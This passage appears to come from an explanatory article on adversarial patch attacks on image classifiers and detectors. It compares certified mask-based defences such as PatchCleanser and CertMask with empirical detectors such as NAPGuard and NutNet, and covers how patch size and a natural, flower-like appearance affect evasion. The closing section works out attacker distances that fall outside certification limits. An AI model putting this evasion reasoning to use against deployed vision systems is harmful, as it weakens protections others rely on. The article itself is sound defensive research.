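*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest version, which only warns of a possible attack. The defence compares the model's answer for the unmasked image with its answer under each mask in the set, and gives a warning if any of them differ. Suppose the model answers correctly for a clean image under every mask. If an attacker adds a patch, at least one mask hides it, and the model still answers correctly under that mask. If the patch makes the unmasked answer wrong, the two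 answers differ and the defence gives a warning.

PatchCleanser, the defence by Xiang and colleagues, also recovers the correct answer, by masking twice:

1. It runs the model once with each mask. If all the answers agree, it accepts that answer.
2. Otherwise, it takes each image whose answer differs from the majority and adds every mask in turn as a second mask. If the answer never changes, the defence accepts it. If no minority answer passes, the defence keeps the majority answer.

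The proof requires the model to classify the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. If one mask hides the patch, the model's answer is therefore correct whatever second mask is added. A wrong minority answer can't pass the second round, because one of the added masks hides the patch and restores the correct answer. If the majority answer is wrong, the mask that hides the patch produces a correct minority answer, which passes.

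The cost rises with the size of the patch because a mask must hide all of it. Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, calculate how many masks are enough. For a square image of width L, square masks of width M and a square patch of width w, the number is

n = ⌈L / (M − w)⌉²

where the brackets mean rounding up. On a 224 by 224 image with masks 100 pixels wide, a 32-pixel patch takes 16 masks and a 71-pixel patch takes 64. Masking in pairs multiplies the difference. Counting single masks and pairs, a complete check needs 136 runs of the model for the small patch and 2,080 for the large one.

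The defender can keep the number of masks constant for a larger patch by making the masks bigger, but then they hide more of the image. With 36 masks, a patch 32 pixels wide (2% of the image) needs masks 70 pixels wide, and a pair can hide up to 20% of the image. A patch 71 pixels wide (10%) needs masks 109 pixels wide, and a pair can hide up to 47%. The model misclassifies more often when nearly half the image is hidden, and the defence can't certify a clean image if any pair of masks causes a misclassification.

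Lyu and colleagues reduce the computation by masking only once, with overlapping masks, so that several masks hide any possible patch. The number of runs then grows in proportion to n instead of n². They report certifying up to 13.4 percentage points more images than PatchCleanser. Under their formula, a larger patch still requires more or larger masks.

### The sizes that certified defences cover

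The usual patch sizes in ImageNet tests are 1%, 2% and 3% of the image. Lyu and colleagues use these sizes and trace them to earlier work, including PatchCleanser. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) calls the same sizes "frequently-used" and gives them as squares 23, 32 and 39 pixels wide. It tests a method for proving that the correct class stays among the model's top few answers. It also tests patches up to 112 pixels wide, so the proofs can handle larger patches, but they hold for fewer images.

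Doan and colleagues tested four certified defences that predate PatchCleanser on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with masks covering 10% of the image. The best certified 3.52% of the images, and another certified none. An image without a proof may still be classified correctly, so the flower patches did not necessarily fool the model on the other 96.48%. The certified share also doesn't depend on how natural the patches look. Doan and colleagues point out that it is the same for every kind of attack, and that a large noise patch would also fall outside the guarantees.

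The table compares this result with newer ones. An image is certified if the proof holds and the answer is correct. Where there are two figures, they are for two different networks.

| Defence | Test images | Patch area | Images certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four defences tested by Doan and colleagues | ImageNet | 10% | 0% to 3.52% |
| *MRCert* | ImageNet | 0.5% | 44.2% |
| *MRCert* | ImageNet | 2% | 24.8% |
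| PatchCleanser, ordinary training | Traffic signs | 2.4% | 1.7% and 4.8% |
| PatchCleanser, mask-aware training | Traffic signs | 2.4% | 53.5% and 60.0% |

The two rows for *MRCert* come closest to isolating the effect of size. Doubling the patch's width from 16 to 32 pixels reduced the certified share by almost half. These figures are low partly because the guarantee is stricter than PatchCleanser's and must also hold for images that already contain a patch when they reach the defence.

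The first row can't be compared directly with the others because the older defences were also much less accurate. Even without a patch, they classified only 40% to 50% of the images correctly, so they couldn't have certified more than that. Some of the improvement since then comes from better methods and networks rather than smaller patches.

*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) shows that a defence may give no useful guarantee even when the patch is within the size it assumes. With ordinary training, the networks misclassified so many masked signs that PatchCleanser could certify almost no images. Mask-aware training raised the certified share to more than half, but lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.6 and 2.4 points. The results come from 2,000 images and one training run per network.

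The same experiment also tested actual patches optimised against the undefended networks. Ordinary PatchCleanser slightly lowered accuracy under attack, from 76.1% without a defence to 72.8% on one network and from 76.6% to 74.6% on the other. With mask-aware training, accuracy under attack was 80.9% and 85.7%. These rates are much higher than the certified shares because the proof must cover the worst possible patch, and the experiment tested only particular ones.

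Guarantees of a warning cover more images than guarantees of a correct answer. Zhou, Wei and colleagues tested their method, HiCert, mainly with patches covering 2% of the image. It warns when the model's answers on masked copies of an image differ from its answer on the unmasked image, and also when the model has low confidence in any of these answers. It can therefore certify some images that the model misclassifies under certain masks. On ImageNet, its certified accuracy was 0.1 points below its accuracy on clean images, compared with a gap of 9.1 points for an earlier method. They report that the best earlier methods failed to certify about one ImageNet image in four. A warning is useful only if the system can then do something safe, such as asking a person to check.

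A flower covering 2% of the image would therefore fall within the range of sizes routinely used to test current defences, while one covering 10% is well outside it. A flower's compact shape also suits the proofs, which usually assume a single square patch. A proof for a 32 by 32 square also covers any flower that fits inside it, but a long, thin patch with the same area as the flower might not fit under the masks.

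### Defences without a proof

Many defences are not proven to work and rely on patches having recognisable features, so a natural appearance can help an attacker evade them. Doan and colleagues tested two networks trained on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images with patches, to teach them to ignore patches. Other researchers had trained the first network, and Doan and colleagues trained the second using another group's method. The table gives the share of images that each network still classified correctly when an attacker added an 11 by 11 pixel patch.

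| Patch | First network (DOA) | Second network (AT-FullLO) |
|---|---|---|
| Patches made with the defenders' own code | 80.4% | 72.2% |
| Noise patches, method of Karmon and colleagues | 84.6% | 78.4% |
| Flowers | 13.8% | 11.0% |

Doan and colleagues suggest that the networks had learned to resist noise and that flowers exploit different weaknesses. The noise patches failed because the search did not find effective ones, not because noise cannot fool the networks. The training may have made effective noise patches harder to find while leaving the weaknesses that the flower search finds.

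These flowers fill a square covering 11.8% of the image, and Doan and colleagues report no result for smaller ones. When the square covered 20%, accuracy on the first network fell further, to 5.6%. CIFAR-10 images are too small for testing a 2% flower, because 2% of a 32 by 32 image is only about 20 pixels.

Other defences try to find the patch and remove it. NAPGuard, from 2024, detects natural-looking patches. Its designers assumed that the fine detail of such patches blends in with the surroundings. Zheng and colleagues compared 11 defences for object detectors, including NAPGuard, using 94 kinds of patch on 94,000 images. The table shows some of their results. The first figure in each cell is the average precision for people after the defence, and the second is how well the area the defence marked overlaps the real patch, from 0 to 100.

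| Defence | Noise-like AdvPatch | Patch by Hu and colleagues | Patch by Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.9% | 73.5% | 71.2% |
| SAC | 52.4%; 20.9 | 73.5%; 0.1 | 71.4%; 1.3 |
| NAPGuard | 74.4%; 65.2 | 81.3%; 10.6 | 74.0%; 35.0 |
| PAD | 68.4%; 21.4 | 83.2%; 25.5 | 84.6%; 18.6 |
| NutNet | 72.3%; 20.8 | 80.5%; 38.9 | 81.3%; 13.0 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that natural-looking patches evade defences better, since most defences improve the detector's results only slightly against them. But these patches did much less harm without a defence, which left less room for improvement. With NutNet, PAD or SAC in place, the detectors still found people more reliably when they wore a natural-looking patch than when they wore AdvPatch. The overlap scores are better evidence of evasion. SAC and NAPGuard, which use networks trained to find patches, located AdvPatch much more accurately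 than the two natural-looking patches. PAD and NutNet, which don't use such networks, showed no consistent difference.

Zheng and colleagues found little difference between natural-looking and noise-like patches in the amount of fine detail, which contradicts the assumption behind NAPGuard. They argue instead that natural-looking patches are difficult to detect because of the data distribution, meaning the mixture of visual features in the patches. The noise-like patches were close to one another by Fréchet inception distance, and the natural-looking ones were further away. A defence that has learned from noise may therefore fail to recognise a patch that looks like a dog. The distances don't establish that natural-looking patches resemble ordinary photographs, and this measure is unreliable for small sets of pictures.

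Retraining supports their explanation more directly. After training on a wider range of patches, NAPGuard reached an average precision of 85.4% against the patch by Hu and colleagues and 85.7% against the one by Lin and colleagues, about the same as against noise. Natural-looking patches had therefore been hard to detect partly because they were unfamiliar. Retraining also improved NAPGuard's results against two kinds of patch left out of the training data, from just over 50% to 73.2% and 70.9%. Neither kind was natural-looking, so it is still unclear whether a defence trained on patches that look like dogs would detect one that looks like a flower.

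Zheng and colleagues also compared patch sizes and found that defences located larger patches more accurately, but detectors performed worse after the defences removed those patches. This is probably because large patches hide more of the person, and a defence that blanks out a patch can't restore what was underneath. A smaller patch is harder to find but leaves more of the person visible.

*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* tested a defence called FNC against larger patches. FNC limits the unusually strong signals that patches tend to produce inside the network. At the usual patch size, a detector with FNC kept an average precision above 53%, compared with 37.3% without it. When the patches were 1.5 times as wide and made with knowledge of the defence, FNC no longer gave a significant advantage. Larger patches made without that knowledge left average precision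 above 60%. These results show that a defence tested at only one size can seem stronger than it is. The patches were noise-like, so the test did not measure the effect of a natural appearance.

Certified defences avoid this uncertainty within their size limits, but they somewhat reduce everyday performance. When Zheng and colleagues put one noise-like patch on each image, the certified defence ObjectSeeker kept YOLOv3's average precision at 69.2%, while NutNet kept it at 87.4%. NutNet's protection is not proven, though, and an attacker who knows how it works may be able to make a more effective patch.

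### Who gains from a smaller patch

A smaller natural patch would help an attacker most if the target is an undefended classifier of whole scenes and people may see the patch. The attacker could then use the same print from 2.24 times as far away, or a print less than half as wide from the same distance. If people are unlikely to look at the patch, the attacker can already use a 2% noise patch. An attacker who edits an image file doesn't need the extra distance, and would gain only if the smaller patch were harder to notice.

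A certified defence's guarantee depends on how much of the image the patch actually covers, not on the smallest area at which the patch would work. Suppose the guarantee holds for patches up to 3% of the image, and a printed flower covers 10% at one metre. If the flower needs 10% to work, it works only within one metre, where it is too large for the guarantee to apply. If it needed only 2%, it would work up to 2.24 metres away without a defence. The guarantee would apply only from √(10/3), or 1.83 metres, where the flower's share falls to 3%. The attacker would therefore gain the range between 1 and 1.83 metres, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

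If the attacker makes the print smaller instead, so that it covers 2% at one metre, the guarantee applies there too. It fails only if the camera comes closer than 82 centimetres, where the flower covers more than 3% of the image. Against this defence, the attacker would do better to keep the large print. The guarantee also applies only to images that the defence can certify, just over half of them in the traffic-sign experiment.
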